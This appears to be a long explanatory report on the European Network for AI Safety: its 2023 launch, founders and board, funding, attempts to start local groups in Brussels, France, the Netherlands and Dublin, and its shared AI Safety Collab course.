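# The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS): its founders, leaders, groups and courses

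## How the European Network for AI Safety began

The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS, pronounced "e-nice") is a small non-profit that tries to connect people and groups across Europe working on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems. In an October 2025 job advertisement, ENAIS gave its mission as "reducing catastrophic and existential AI risks"; an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Volunteers launched the network in March 2023. It has since had paid directors, helped to start several local groups and built up a shared introductory course, AI Safety Collab, which is now its main work.

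ENAIS does field-building, which means recruiting, teaching and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. For example, in a later project, *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels*, Gergő Gáspár proposed a new group for the city that would run courses for policy professionals, help students to start university groups, and hold meetups and perhaps invitation-only dinners. This work is meant to address a shortage of people. Gáspár wrote that the AI safety community and the EU AI Office, the European Commission's office for AI regulation, both lacked senior talent, and that only a few organisations were trying to reach professionals. Gáspár also acknowledged that a new group could do harm in a city so important to AI policy, and asked anyone who thought the plan was a mistake to write in.

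The network has roots in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. Gáspár founded EA's Hungarian group. Dušan Nešić, a later board member, announced the Serbian group in October 2022, according to Nešić's list of posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Esben Kran, who announced ENAIS, has sat on the Danish group's board, according to *Esben Kran*, a short biography from Apart Research, the research institute Kran founded.

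This overlap is common in the field, and some people in it are unhappy about it. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe*, a 2025 essay by a field-builder based in Zürich, says that much of the discussion of AI risk takes place at EA groups and conferences. This gives AI safety venues and contacts that it would otherwise have to build from nothing. But organisers cannot present an EA conference to outsiders as an AI safety conference, and EA members who care more about other causes may drift away. The essay recommends more separate infrastructure for AI safety. ENAIS had its own name from the start, but Kran did not give distance from EA as a reason for the name, and he announced the network on the EA Forum.

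### A scattered field

Kran (2023) wrote in *Announcing the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS)* that European researchers and field-builders had founded the network because they saw how little the region's groups had to do with one another. He gave no figures, but others in the field described the same thing. Magdalena Wache, an independent AI safety researcher, organised a retreat with Carolin Basilowski at which all but one of the participants lived in Europe, most of them in Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. Afterwards, Wache contrasted the San Francisco Bay Area, where the field has a hub, with continental Europe, where AI safety people are spread over many places. She also came away feeling that a European AI safety community existed. This is one organiser's impression of a self-selected gathering, but it comes from outside ENAIS.

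*Scaling AI Safety in Europe* explains why it matters that groups rarely talk, which Kran did not. People stay interested in a subject when they can meet others in person, in their own language and without a long journey, so it makes sense to have a group in each city. These groups are usually run by volunteers, often students or people from the local EA group. When some members later want to work in the field, the group may not be able to help them much further, because its organisers lack the money and contacts to connect promising members with employers, mentors or funders. Somebody has to link the groups to each other and to the places where the jobs are. Two years after ENAIS began, the essay still described the field outside the two main hubs, around Berkeley and London, as "relatively scattered".

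Kran gave three reasons for a body covering only Europe. It could deal with local matters such as the EU AI Act, which was then still a draft. Its members could work together more smoothly. And travel without routine border checks within the Schengen area would make events easier to arrange.

These reasons do not all apply to the same countries. The AI Act is EU law. Schengen includes Switzerland and Norway, which are outside the EU, and excludes Ireland, which is in it. Britain is in neither the EU nor Schengen, although London is the largest AI safety hub in Europe. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* says that Britain has made it much harder for other Europeans to travel and work there. Kran's argument was therefore strongest for the continent, and he promised a newsletter covering "Continental Europe". By 2025, however, ENAIS counted the UK as part of Europe in its job advertisement and said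 it had helped to start a group in Dublin.

### What the announcement offered

Kran published the announcement on 22 March 2023. It received 124 points from readers' votes, more than any of his other listed forum posts, most of which advertise research hackathons or report their results. He invited readers to a one-hour launch event on 5 April. The organisers planned to include a brief account of ENAIS, short talks by people from several countries about activities there, and time to socialise. They first set the event for 19:00, then moved it back an hour to avoid a clash with another event.

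The network's main offering was a database of members. Anyone could join by filling in a form about their interests, location and openness to collaboration, and members could choose to be visible only to other members. Kran said the database was meant to show which organisations in Europe worked on AI safety and to help people find collaborators in their own city, including co-founders for a company or non-profit. The organisers said they would email people who had already submitted their details to ask for an update. One reader commented under the post that the form was close to unusable on a phone and that they had lost about ten minutes of typing.

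The network's new website also had a map alongside the database. Green markers showed cities with an AI safety group, and blue ones showed individual researchers or smaller groups. Kran called the map incomplete and asked readers to add to it. Such a map depends on volunteers to keep it accurate, but a newcomer in, say, Tallinn or Porto could use it to find out whether anyone nearby works on AI safety.

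Members could also organise their own events under the ENAIS name, with help from other members. A European name might make an event run by a few people in one city look less like a private hobby, and lending it required almost nothing from the network. Kran did not describe any check on who used the name.

It is harder to tell how much of the rest existed in March 2023. The best guide is Kran's use of the present tense for the website, the database, a quarterly newsletter, events, one-to-one career advice, and support for people who wanted to build a similar network in another region. The website and the sign-up form were in use that day, but a quarterly newsletter can hardly have had much of a record at launch, and Kran gave no numbers for career advice.

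Kran described a second set of services as plans. ENAIS would support new communities and coworking spaces and help independent researchers with practical matters. These researchers often live on grants, without the backing of a university or company, so they must handle their own contracts, tax and social insurance. Kran's examples were helping them get funding and find an employer of record, a firm that formally employs a person and runs the payroll while somebody else directs or funds the work. He also hoped that the network would bring technical researchers and policymakers together, and so improve proposals such as the AI Act. This depended on policymakers using the network, and Kran did not explain how ENAIS would get them to use it.

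Kran wrote that the longer-term strategy "might include" communicating with policymakers, coordinating events, reaching out to researchers, incubating new communities, and regranting, in which an organisation takes money from a large donor and passes it on in smaller grants. Of these, ENAIS most clearly took up incubation, later helping new city and national groups.

Regranting would have changed the network's position most, because it would have let the network decide where the next group started, rather than only introduce people who had already made contact. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* emphasises this difference. It attributes part of the success of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups around the world, to its ability to distribute funding, and calls for something similar for AI safety.

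The essay also recommends building in the opposite order to ENAIS. A city group should come first and grow into a national organisation, whose staff know the country's language, politics and institutions. Strong national organisations will then start coordinating almost by default, since their leaders meet at conferences, and an international network can grow out of one or several of them and benefit from their reputation. A commenter on the essay doubted one part of this, because groups elsewhere might be slow to join a network that carried one country's name. ENAIS avoided that problem by starting at the European level with a neutral name, but this meant it had no established parent organisation to lend it staff or credibility.

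### A temporary board

In 2023 ENAIS had no permanent staff. Kran described its "coordination board" as a decentralised group of temporary volunteers across Europe, who had taken the first steps and expected to hand over to others. They expected one or more people in permanent positions to set the long-term direction. Readers of the announcement could register their interest in a board seat or an executive post, but the organisers would open these only once they had funding, which might take several months.

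"Directors" means different things in the early and later documents. In the 2023 plan, directors were the people who would run ENAIS and devise its strategy, with guidance from a board. The later board of directors, which is separate from the coordination board, oversees an executive director and approves major programmes and spending. The volunteers of 2023 had no executive director to oversee and did the work themselves. The announcement does not list the coordination board's members.

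The volunteers left the strategy to people they could not yet hire. The weakness of this arrangement was that nobody had the job of choosing among the many things ENAIS might do until money arrived. But it was also sensible, because the few volunteers did not commit a future director to plans they had no means to carry out themselves.

### Who counts as a founder

No document from the launch lists the founders. The announcement credits European researchers and field-builders in general, and ends by thanking nine people "involved" in a decentralised effort: Richard Annilo, Tomas Bueno Momčilović, Per Ivar Friborg, Gergő Gáspár, Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Jesse Hoogland, Georgios Kaklamanos, Walter Laurito and Karl von Wendt. It does not describe what each did. At least one of them, Hoelscher-Obermaier, had a close tie to Kran. He gives his position on a mentoring website as co-director of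 Apart Research.

Teun van der Weij, who is not on that list, has the clearest claim to the title. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, states in its profile *Teun van der Weij* that he "co-founded" ENAIS before he joined MATS in the winter of 2024. MATS had no part in the launch, and participants probably supply much of what goes into such profiles, so this may be van der Weij's own account. There is some independent support for it, however. The announcement appears among the posts on both van der Weij's and Nešić's EA Forum accounts, although Kran was its lead author. Nešić's account also lists a post about a retreat for EA members from Serbia and Hungary, whose lead author was Tatiana Nesic Skuratova. The most likely explanation is that the forum lists a post under each of its co-authors, and that Kran, van der Weij and Nešić wrote the announcement together.

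If so, the gap between MATS's profile and the announcement is easy to explain, because authors do not normally thank themselves. Kran's name is also missing from the thanks, and that does not mean Kran had no part in the launch. The nine names are probably the people the authors wanted to credit besides themselves, which brings the known launch group to about twelve.

Kran does not seem to call himself a founder of ENAIS. Apart Research's biography calls him the founder of Apart but mentions only a seat on the board of ENAIS. The Danish Pioneer Centre for AI's page *Esben Kran* puts "Co-director" above the names of both organisations, which could suggest that he ran ENAIS too. The title more likely refers only to Apart, since a 2025 ENAIS advertisement describes him as co-director of Apart and a member of the ENAIS board.

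It is less certain that Jonathan Claybrough helped start the network. FOSDEM's *Jonathan Claybrough* (2024), a speaker biography for a software conference in Brussels, places him on the board by February 2024, but neither the thanks nor the forum lists connect him with the launch.

It is therefore fair to call van der Weij a co-founder, and at least as fair to call Kran one. The evidence for Nešić is apparent co-authorship and a later board seat. The evidence for the other nine is a line thanking them, which may refer to anything from months of work to a few useful conversations. Four of the twelve were on the board in October 2025: Kran, Nešić, van der Weij and Gáspár, who had by then also served as executive director.

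## Who has run ENAIS and who has paid for it

By 2024 the volunteers who launched ENAIS had begun to hand over to permanent directors. Jonathan Claybrough, who was on the board by February, also sat on the board of EffiSciences, a French non-profit, according to FOSDEM. By August ENAIS had two co-directors, Gergő Gáspár and Manuel Allgaier, a former director of EA Germany. Gáspár named them both in the call for a Brussels group, which he posted on 7 August, according to his list of posts on LessWrong, a forum widely used in AI safety.

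The fullest list dates from 3 October 2025, when ENAIS advertised for a successor to Gáspár. *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)* (gergo and ENAIS, 2025), posted under Gáspár's username, names five board members and four people in operations and policy. The table shows both lists, which come from ENAIS itself.

| Person | ENAIS role and other posts, August 2024 | ENAIS role and other posts, October 2025 |
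|---|---|---|
| Gergő Gáspár | Co-director; founder of EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary | Board member; incoming director of EA UK |
| Manuel Allgaier | Co-director; no other current post given | Not listed |
| Esben Kran | Board member; co-director of Apart Research | Board member; co-director of Apart Research, board member of Talos, which runs AI policy fellowships |
| Dušan Nešić | Board member; operations lead at PIBBSS, a research organisation, and founder of EA Serbia and AIS Hub Serbia | Board member; same posts |
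| Jonathan Claybrough | Board member; on the board of EffiSciences | Board member; on the board of EffiSciences, research contractor at CeSIA, a French AI safety centre |
| Teun van der Weij | Staff; scholar at MATS | Board member; technical staff at Apollo Research |
| Dennis Howell | Not listed | Head of operations; co-founder of AIS Tulsa and the Dutch Network for AI Safety |
| Kambar Orazbekov | Not listed | Policy lead; same role at AI Safety Hungary |
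| Lili Csabai | Not listed | Operations officer for AI Safety Collab; head of operations at EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary |
| Evander Hammer | Not listed | Operations volunteer for AI Safety Collab; organiser of ML4Good bootcamps |

Allgaier had probably left by March 2025, when Gáspár signed as "Director" rather than co-director on ENAIS's call for someone to found a Dutch group. ENAIS does not seem to have announced the change. In February 2026 EA UK, the national EA organisation, announced Gáspár as its new director and wrote that he had been a part-time director of ENAIS for the past two years. This suggests he started in early 2024, or a few months earlier if the two years ended with the October advertisement.

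The lists may leave people out. On the EA Forum, ENAIS credits Orazbekov and a Rafael A with announcing a policy course in mid-2025, but the October staff list does not include Rafael A.

### What the board decides

The division of power is close to the one Kran sketched in 2023. The new director would choose ENAIS's main programmes, start new ones and raise money for them. The director could also decide whether to keep helping new local groups.

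The director must get the board's approval for major new programmes and significant expenses, according to gergo and ENAIS, and reports to it on a monthly call about progress, partnerships and fundraising. This is fairly close supervision for a half-time post, with a call after about every hundred hours of work. The advertisement does not specify what amount counts as "significant", who appoints board members or how long they serve. These gaps may matter little unless the director and the board disagreed over a programme, in which case they would need to know who had the final say and who could replace whom.

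The pay gives a good idea of the organisation's size. ENAIS offered a six-month contract for 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour, depending on experience and location. Over about 26 weeks, the total would be between €13,000 (520 hours at €25) and €26,000 (650 hours at €40). A full year at the top of the range would cost €52,000.

This pay was modest even compared with what ENAIS proposed for a similar job in Brussels. In December 2024, ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* gave a target salary of €80,000 to €120,000 before tax for the head of a group that did not yet exist, and noted that the funding was not yet secured. If the salary was for a 40-hour week, it comes to about €38 to €58 an hour, and the best-paid director of ENAIS would have earned about the bottom of that range.

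ENAIS could renew the contract if the director did well and there was enough money, and part of the director's job was to find money. Six months at half-time is very little in which to learn the organisation, choose a strategy and persuade a funder to pay for it. But the director did not have to keep the main course going as well, because Howell already led AI Safety Collab. That course also shows how far a small core of staff can stretch. *Better Futures Fellowship*, AI Safety Collab's page for a 2026 course, counts more than 1,000 participants and 173 trained facilitators over eleven rounds of courses. (The advertisement's "thousands of participants" is closer to the page's count of applicants, 2,361.)

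### Who leads ENAIS now

ENAIS wanted the new director to start between mid-November and early December 2025, after about three rounds of selection. It does not seem to have announced an appointment, and its posts from the summer of 2026 name only the people who run the courses. On 26 June, Csabai, Orazbekov and Howell proposed a nine-week fellowship on how to make the long-term future go well if humanity survives. Their post, *AIS Collab is Piloting an AGI Preparedness Course* (Lili, Kambar and Dennis, 2026), gives Howell's address for questions. On 24 July, AIS Collab (2026) postponed the start of the course by three weeks. Five days later, ENAIS (2026) invited applications in *Applications Open*, again with Howell as the contact.

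This is the latest evidence of who is active, but it does not show who is in charge. ENAIS may have a director who leaves course announcements to the course team. It may also have hired nobody, or hired somebody who left when the first six months ended. The fellowship is slight evidence of a vacancy, because the job advertisement made the director responsible for designing new programmes, and the staff presented this one themselves. If the board considered the fellowship a major programme, it should have approved it under the October 2025 rules.

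It is also unclear whether Gáspár is still on the board. In October 2025 he was due to help choose the new director and settle them in. His current EA Forum biography, under the name gergo, describes his time at ENAIS as past and does not mention a board seat, though it says he still leads AI Safety Hungary.

### One known grant

The only easily traced grant to ENAIS is $55,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds a great deal of work on existential risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists it in a table of grants from the second half of 2023, but a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, recommended it through a different group of advisers. The Fund included Lightspeed's figures at Tallinn's request. The Fund's own process awarded ENAIS nothing in that round, though ENAIS may not have applied.

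The grant was just over 0.5% of the $9.62 million that Lightspeed recommended, and about the size of some of its grants for a single research project. It was worth roughly €50,000 at the time, enough to pay one part-time director for about a year at the top of the 2025 range, or for two years at the bottom.

The Lightspeed grant probably paid for the first directors, though this is an inference from the dates, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table gives no purpose for the money. Kran had written that ENAIS would open permanent posts once it had funding. The Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the first half of that year, does not list ENAIS. Gáspár seems to have become a director soon after the Lightspeed grant.

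There is no clear sign of a grant from EA Funds, Manifund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which often support this kind of work, though one may exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund may also have supported ENAIS in a later round. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Hungary* records $22,450 for that group's seminars, career guidance and support for fellowships. The group is closely connected to ENAIS, so this grant is easy to mistake for one to ENAIS. In December 2024 and March 2025, ENAIS wrote that it was discussing with funders how to start city and national groups around the world. The outcome of those talks is unclear.

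ENAIS could not pay facilitators, who lead the weekly discussion groups, in the winter 2026 round of its AI Safety Collab course "due to funding constraints". It gave this explanation on 1 January 2026, in reply to a reader's question under *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter*, by ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025), a call for local organisers. A listing of the same course on a website for the EA movement, *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026*, states that backing from Lightspeed ensures "reliable funding". But AI generated the listing's text, according to a notice on the page, so ENAIS's own reply is much better evidence. The backing mentioned in the listing may be the 2023 grant.

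Paying facilitators would be expensive for an organisation of this size, because the cost grows with every new group. A round of 200 people in groups of eight would need 25 facilitators. Paying each of them €25 an hour for three hours a week, over the four weeks of discussions, would cost €7,500, more than half of the cheapest six-month contract for a director. Using volunteers makes a free course possible, but it limits ENAIS to facilitators who can afford to work unpaid.

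It is not clear which legal body receives ENAIS's money. FOSDEM's biography of Claybrough calls ENAIS a non-profit, which could refer to a registered organisation or only to its aims. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table, the receiving charity is listed as "TBD", as it is for most of the smaller Lightspeed grants. Some groups in the field have no charity of their own and receive grants through another organisation, as PIBBSS did in the same round through Epistea, a Czech association. If ENAIS is registered in its own right, its board members probably have legal duties and may have to file accounts. If it has a host like Epistea, the host is legally responsible for the money, and the ENAIS board may have only as much power as the host allows.

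### People with several jobs

All nine people on the October 2025 list had a role somewhere else. This is not surprising, since even the director's job was half-time. Few people can live on €13,000 for six months' work, and fewer can plan around a contract that may not be renewed. Someone who splits the week between ENAIS and a national group can make a career of field-building even if neither organisation could employ them full-time.

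ENAIS also gets knowledge that it could not afford to buy. Nešić has started national groups and can tell a new organiser what the first year is like. Apollo Research, the kind of organisation that many people on the courses would like to join, lists Van der Weij among its technical staff. Howell helped found the Dutch network, which ENAIS says it helped start, so he knows what that process is like for a founder.

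The overlap could also make some decisions awkward, though there is no sign that anyone has acted improperly. Orazbekov and Csabai both work for AI Safety Hungary, which Gáspár leads. If he is still on the ENAIS board, a new director would report to a board that includes him, and might hesitate to cut Orazbekov's and Csabai's hours or replace them, even with good reason.

Gáspár also co-founded Amplify, a marketing agency for field-building projects. While he was director, ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* offered local organisers Amplify's help with advertising. Organisers paid for the advertisements but not for Amplify's work, which was useful to small groups with no marketing experience. But Amplify depends on donors too, and published an appeal for funds in November 2025, so it could benefit from having more campaigns to show them. If ENAIS had to choose between Amplify and another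 agency, Gáspár would have a stake in the result, and the other board members would do better to decide without him.

Fundraising is harder to keep separate, because ENAIS and its board members' employers approach some of the same donors. PIBBSS, EffiSciences and Apollo Research appear in the same 2023 table as ENAIS, with PIBBSS listed at $186,000 and EffiSciences at $10,000. A board member who hears that a donor has money to give may have to decide whether to tell ENAIS or their own employer first.

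## Which groups belong to ENAIS and which it helped to start

ENAIS has members, but joining commits them to very little. In the 2023 announcement, Kran invited readers to "become a member of the network" by filling in the form for its database. ENAIS does not seem to charge a fee, set conditions for joining or let members vote, including on who sits on the board. It does not seem to have branches either. When Gáspár proposed the Brussels group, he wrote that its founding team and advisers would decide its strategy and name.

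Saying that a group "belongs" to ENAIS could mean that it appears in ENAIS's directory or on its map, joins its monthly calls, uses its shared course, or started partly because of ENAIS. Any one of these can be true without the others.

An entry in the directory or on the map is the weakest evidence that a group is connected to ENAIS. Organisers add their own groups to the map, so a marker may show only that someone in that city once submitted a form.

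Groups that use AI Safety Collab are more closely tied to ENAIS, because both sides take on work. According to ENAIS and colleagues, an organiser spends about 15 minutes signing a group up, and ENAIS then handles applications and most of the administration. In the summer 2025 round, ENAIS also expected organisers to talk individually with engaged participants after the course. But groups sign up for one round at a time and can take part from outside Europe.

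ENAIS claims to have helped start only a few groups. In October 2025, gergo and ENAIS gave two examples, AI Safety Dublin and the Dutch Network for AI Safety. ENAIS also shared the launch announcement of AI Safety Berlin in February 2025, in which the organisers wrote that they had no funding and were working "entirely in a personal capacity". There is no sign that ENAIS did more than pass on their message.

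### Calls and a newsletter for organisers

From November 2024, ENAIS invited European field-builders to a monthly video call, usually on the last Tuesday. The calls lasted 25 minutes, from 17:45 to 18:10, so if ten groups came, each would have two and a half minutes, enough to ask for help or mention an event but not to plan anything together. ENAIS does not seem to have published attendance figures.

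Gáspár also wrote a newsletter for organisers. Its sixth edition came out in February 2025, so if it was monthly, the first appeared around September 2024. *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (Gáspár, 2025) lists conferences and retreats from Sheffield to Mexico City, and fellowships and job openings at other organisations. Gáspár offered advice by email to anyone running a group and invited readers to suggest items through ENAIS's Slack workspace.

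AI safety has close ties to effective altruism (EA), but Gáspár had met people interested in AI safety who thought that EA conferences were not for them. He asked organisers to tell their members that they could attend anyway. He wrote that much of the programme was about AI safety and that he went mainly to meet others in the field.

The newsletter depended on one busy person, Gáspár, who often failed to finish an edition before the month ended. Partly for this reason, in April he began numbering editions instead of naming them after months, though he still expected to send about one a month (Gáspár, 2025, *Funding and job opportunities, events, and thoughts on professionals*).

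### How ENAIS tries to start a group

ENAIS calls its work on new groups "seeding", which begins with finding partners who know the area. For Brussels, these were Tom Dugnoille, a software engineer who helped run the city's EA group, and Armand Bosquillon de Jenlis, an independent researcher who had lived in Belgium for 31 years. Agus Covarrubias, who supported AI safety groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, backed the project.

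ENAIS and its partners then publish a job description for a founder, usually titled executive director, and ask interested people to fill in a short form. Readers can also suggest someone else, anonymously if they like. ENAIS used the form to find out how many suitable people there were in each place. It is not a job application, because the job has no funding yet.

After that, ENAIS planned either to hold an open hiring round or to help the best candidates apply for grants themselves. The second option is much cheaper for ENAIS, but it leaves most of the risk with the founder, who could spend months on applications and end up with neither a salary nor a group.

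Around the start of 2025, Gáspár extended the offer to people anywhere. ENAIS would help founders with fundraising, strategy, mentoring and contacts, and would look for people in their area who were already interested in AI safety. It preferred founders who might eventually work on the group for at least 20 hours a week. Gáspár made an exception for mid-career and senior professionals, who could get close support even if they did not plan to change careers. He thought they would attract others with similar experience. He was willing to have a short call with student organisers but referred them to Kairos, which supports university groups.

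One commenter thought a local group might be the safest kind of AI safety organisation to start, because others had already shown that the model works. That is fair for courses and meetups, but it is less clear that many cities can support a paid director, the role ENAIS was advertising.

### Brussels and France

Brussels was an attractive place to start a group because several think tanks there already worked on AI safety, but no group with paid staff brought the wider community together. Gáspár knew of no AI safety groups at the city's universities, and the senior people in the think tanks were too busy with their own work to teach newcomers. A founder could use their contacts to attract policy professionals, and Gáspár thought courses could introduce AI safety to hundreds of them a year.

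He considered the risks "significantly higher" than for a group in another city, but did not describe them. Presumably the main one was that clumsy newcomers could damage the reputation of people who had spent years building trust with officials. The plan partly allowed for this. For example, the group would not seek meetings with people at the European Parliament, because the think tanks were better placed to do so. Gáspár also asked for volunteers to look for weaknesses in the strategy.

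A commenter pointed out that Brussels already had a route into AI policy. Training for Good, a non-profit, ran an eight-week fellowship on EU technology policy that took 12 people from about 300 applicants, and many of the fellows went on to six-month internships. The commenter, a former fellow, thought others from the programme might help the new group. But the numbers support Gáspár's case, because about 288 people who wanted to learn about the subject did not get a place.

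In December 2024, four months after the proposal, ENAIS advertised for a founder who would start the first programmes in early 2025. It published a nearly identical advertisement for France at about the same time. The French salary was €55,000 to €80,000 before tax, well below the Brussels range, but ENAIS estimated both at roughly €42,000 to €62,000 after tax. ENAIS seems to have intended the same take-home pay for both founders, unless somebody copied the figure from one advertisement to the other.

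The French plan is harder to understand. France already had CeSIA, which came out of EffiSciences. With Claybrough on its board, ENAIS must have known about CeSIA, but the advertisement does not mention it or explain how a second national organisation would work alongside it. Perhaps ENAIS wanted somebody to concentrate on meetups, careers and student groups.

Neither group seems to have started. By 17 February 2025, Gáspár said he had made both calls "some time ago" and had begun to think about organisations with no fixed location, such as one for information security specialists (*What new x- or s-risk fieldbuilding organisations would you like to see?*, 2025). Gergo and ENAIS did not mention Brussels or France in October, though they did not claim to list every group ENAIS had helped.

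BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that runs AI safety courses, has since done part of what the Brussels group was meant to do. It invited people to its first gathering in the city, *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, and later presented another, *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, where two people who wrote a report on Europe and advanced AI were due to speak. BlueDot named neither ENAIS nor a local AI safety group as a partner. The events gave people a chance to meet, but they did not give the city an organiser responsible for following up with them.

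### The Netherlands

The Dutch case began before ENAIS was looking for founders. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* (HenningB and Herbert, 2023) described an experiment in which Dutch groups met once a month. HenningB is a forum username, and James Herbert was later a co-director of EA Netherlands. Student groups from five cities took part, along with ENAIS, the Existential Risk Observatory and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the largest AI training runs. ENAIS reported receiving money for part-time salaries, which is consistent with the Lightspeed grant.

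Across five local groups, 162 people had completed an introductory course and 74 had attended hackathons. But people who finished a course had little to do next, there were few senior mentors, and volunteers ran many of the groups. The forum proposed to try three activities for course graduates, work out how to approach established academics, and hold a national event for at least 200 people, all by mid-2024.

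The forum gave up most of these plans after its second meeting, when the organisers realised that nobody had time for the working groups meant to carry them out. HenningB and Herbert expected the forum to go on sharing information and discussing problems, but probably no more.

One solution was to hire a director. In March 2025, Gáspár, Landes and colleagues advertised the job in *AIS Netherlands is looking for a Founding Executive Director (EOI form)*. The director would support nine or more local groups and work with existing research and advocacy organisations. The full-time salary would be €45,000 to €78,000 before tax, but again no funding had been secured. Unlike the French advertisement, this one named its local backers. Herbert signed it, as did the director of the Existential Risk Observatory, the founders of groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam, and Joshua Landes of BlueDot.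 They proposed to judge the new organisation partly by how many people won research fellowships, founded projects or moved into AI safety careers.

A national organisation followed under a different name, the Dutch Network for AI Safety. It hosted its launch evening in Amsterdam with BlueDot and EA Netherlands, and BlueDot advertised the event as *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*. Staff from both of these organisations had signed the call for a founder. Herbert, who also helped to run the forum, signed as a representative of EA Netherlands.

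BlueDot did not mention ENAIS in its invitation. The main evidence that ENAIS helped to start the Network is therefore ENAIS's own statement, along with Howell's role as a co-founder, which makes the claim believable. How much ENAIS contributed is unknown. Howell may have answered the advertisement, or he may have started the Network with Dutch colleagues and had only informal help from ENAIS. It is also unclear whether anyone received the advertised salary.

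Safe AI Netherlands has a similar name to the Dutch Network but is a separate organisation, and does not appear to be its successor. Its director, Alexander Müller, describes it as the national AI safety organisation, with chapters in Groningen (the founding chapter), Utrecht and Amsterdam. He lists the Dutch Network among its collaborations, and would be unlikely to describe a predecessor that way. The Netherlands therefore seems to have gone from having no national organisation to having two within a few years, with the Dutch Network built around a national call and Safe AI Netherlands growing out of the Groningen group.

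### Dublin

AI Safety Dublin is the only group that itself confirms a link to ENAIS. Its team page lists Gáspár as a co-director of ENAIS, but the group does not specify what Gáspár did for it.

The dates of AI Safety Dublin's activities suggest that he gave advice rather than looked for a founder. The group ran its first listed course in March 2024, five months before ENAIS published the Brussels proposal, and ENAIS does not seem to have advertised for a founder in Dublin. Two more courses followed that summer, then a meetup in January 2025. The group says its community has more than 200 people, but not whether they attend events or have only signed up for news. Outside evidence of its activity comes from PyData Ireland, a network for people who work with data, which held a session with the group on the difficulties of building responsible AI.

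### Should Europe have a larger network?

In an essay on scaling AI safety in Europe, a Zürich field-builder was glad that ENAIS existed but wanted "something much bigger". The field-builder thought ENAIS had not become that probably because it had too little money and Europe's national organisations were still too weak, and so advised building up the national organisations first.

ENAIS's record partly supports this view. It has results in Dublin and the Netherlands, where local people were already running courses, but few in Brussels and France, where it advertised for a founder and hoped that funding would follow. Safe AI Netherlands grew from one city to several, as the essay recommends. But four attempts are too few to prove much, and the lack of funding could explain the failures just as well.

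The Dutch forum is evidence against the essay's claim that several local groups in a country need only coordinate to become a national organisation. The Dutch groups did coordinate, but after two meetings they found they had no time to act on what they had agreed. They needed someone whose job was to do that work, and an outside body such as ENAIS can help to find that person.

The two approaches also overlap. The essay's author wanted an international network to start groups in countries that had no national organisation, which ENAIS was also trying to do. In the comments, the author suggested beginning with monthly calls between neighbouring organisations, and ENAIS had held such calls since 2024.

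Money is the larger difference. The essay's example of cheap field-building is the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to animal protein and gives each of its local groups about $1,000 a year. At that rate, ENAIS's 2023 grant of $55,000 would have supported about 55 groups for one year, with nothing left for a director. The grant could not have covered one founder's salary at the top of the Brussels range.

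ENAIS has also had some influence outside Europe, as Kran had hoped. The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) launched the Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) to connect the region's researchers and policymakers. BAISH's *LANAIS Launch Event* describes the network as "inspired by the European network" and reports that 64 people attended the online launch. It does not mention any money or practical help from ENAIS.

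## The courses ENAIS runs and what their figures show

AI Safety Collab lets many local groups offer one introductory course together. Participants read set material each week and discuss it in groups of five to ten, online or in person, with a volunteer facilitator. A local organiser advertises the course in one city, university or country and looks for facilitators. ENAIS does most of the remaining work. For the early 2026 round, ENAIS and colleagues promised to handle applications and scheduling, train the facilitators, and provide advertising templates and support on Slack.

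ENAIS gradually asked less of the organisers. In its spring 2025 call, AI Safety Collab asked them to join a coordination call, copy an application form for their own group and, ideally, find enough facilitators for all their members. Groups that could not find enough would get help from the common pool. By the summer 2025 call, finding facilitators was optional.

For the 2026 round, ENAIS estimated that organisers would spend 2 to 10 hours a week on the course until applications closed, then up to 3 hours a week while it ran, depending on whether they also led a group. Most of this work was recruitment, which is hard to do from another country.

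### The case for sharing a course

In *Your group needs all the help it can get (FBB #1)* (gergo, 2025), Gáspár argued for sharing the work of organising introductory courses. Almost every university group runs one, and it takes up most of the organisers' time during the semester. Many of them make the same mistakes or solve the same problems separately. If an experienced team did this work once for everybody, organisers could spend more time on their own learning or on projects that have to be run locally, such as bootcamps. Sharing could also help a group survive when its leader moves away, because a member who cannot spare ten hours a week to run the group may still be able to lead one or two discussions.

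Chris Leong, who had organised courses for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, agreed. He had found scheduling painful even though it did not take many hours, and thought far more people would volunteer to lead discussions than to handle logistics. He expected national groups to benefit most and university groups least, because students on one campus can easily meet in person.

Adam Jones of BlueDot Impact was more doubtful. BlueDot had tried to help a few groups in this way and found that a third party could create more work than it saved, especially on small courses. Groups wanted their own facilitators, different readings or translated material. Whenever a facilitator fell ill or a room was unavailable, one more set of people had to be told. Jones suggested building tools and templates that groups could use themselves, and advised against taking over the "human" side of operations, which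 is much of what ENAIS does.

Gáspár called this the main question the programme depended on. He replied that AI Safety Collab had already run fairly standard courses for several groups, and that most groups would give up some choice in return for the help. But Jones had also pointed out that people content with a standard course could take BlueDot's. The best answer is probably that a local group can keep in touch with its members after the course, which is why ENAIS asked organisers to talk individually with engaged participants.

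There is little evidence on whether sharing saves time. AIS Collab Germany, which ran early rounds of the course, estimated in a public report that the work took 9 to 10 hours for each person who finished, which it considered similar to other introductory programmes. That is roughly 300 hours for a round that 30 people finish. However, the German team managed only about ten groups, and a larger programme might need fewer hours per person because it can reuse its forms and training.

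### From Germany to ENAIS

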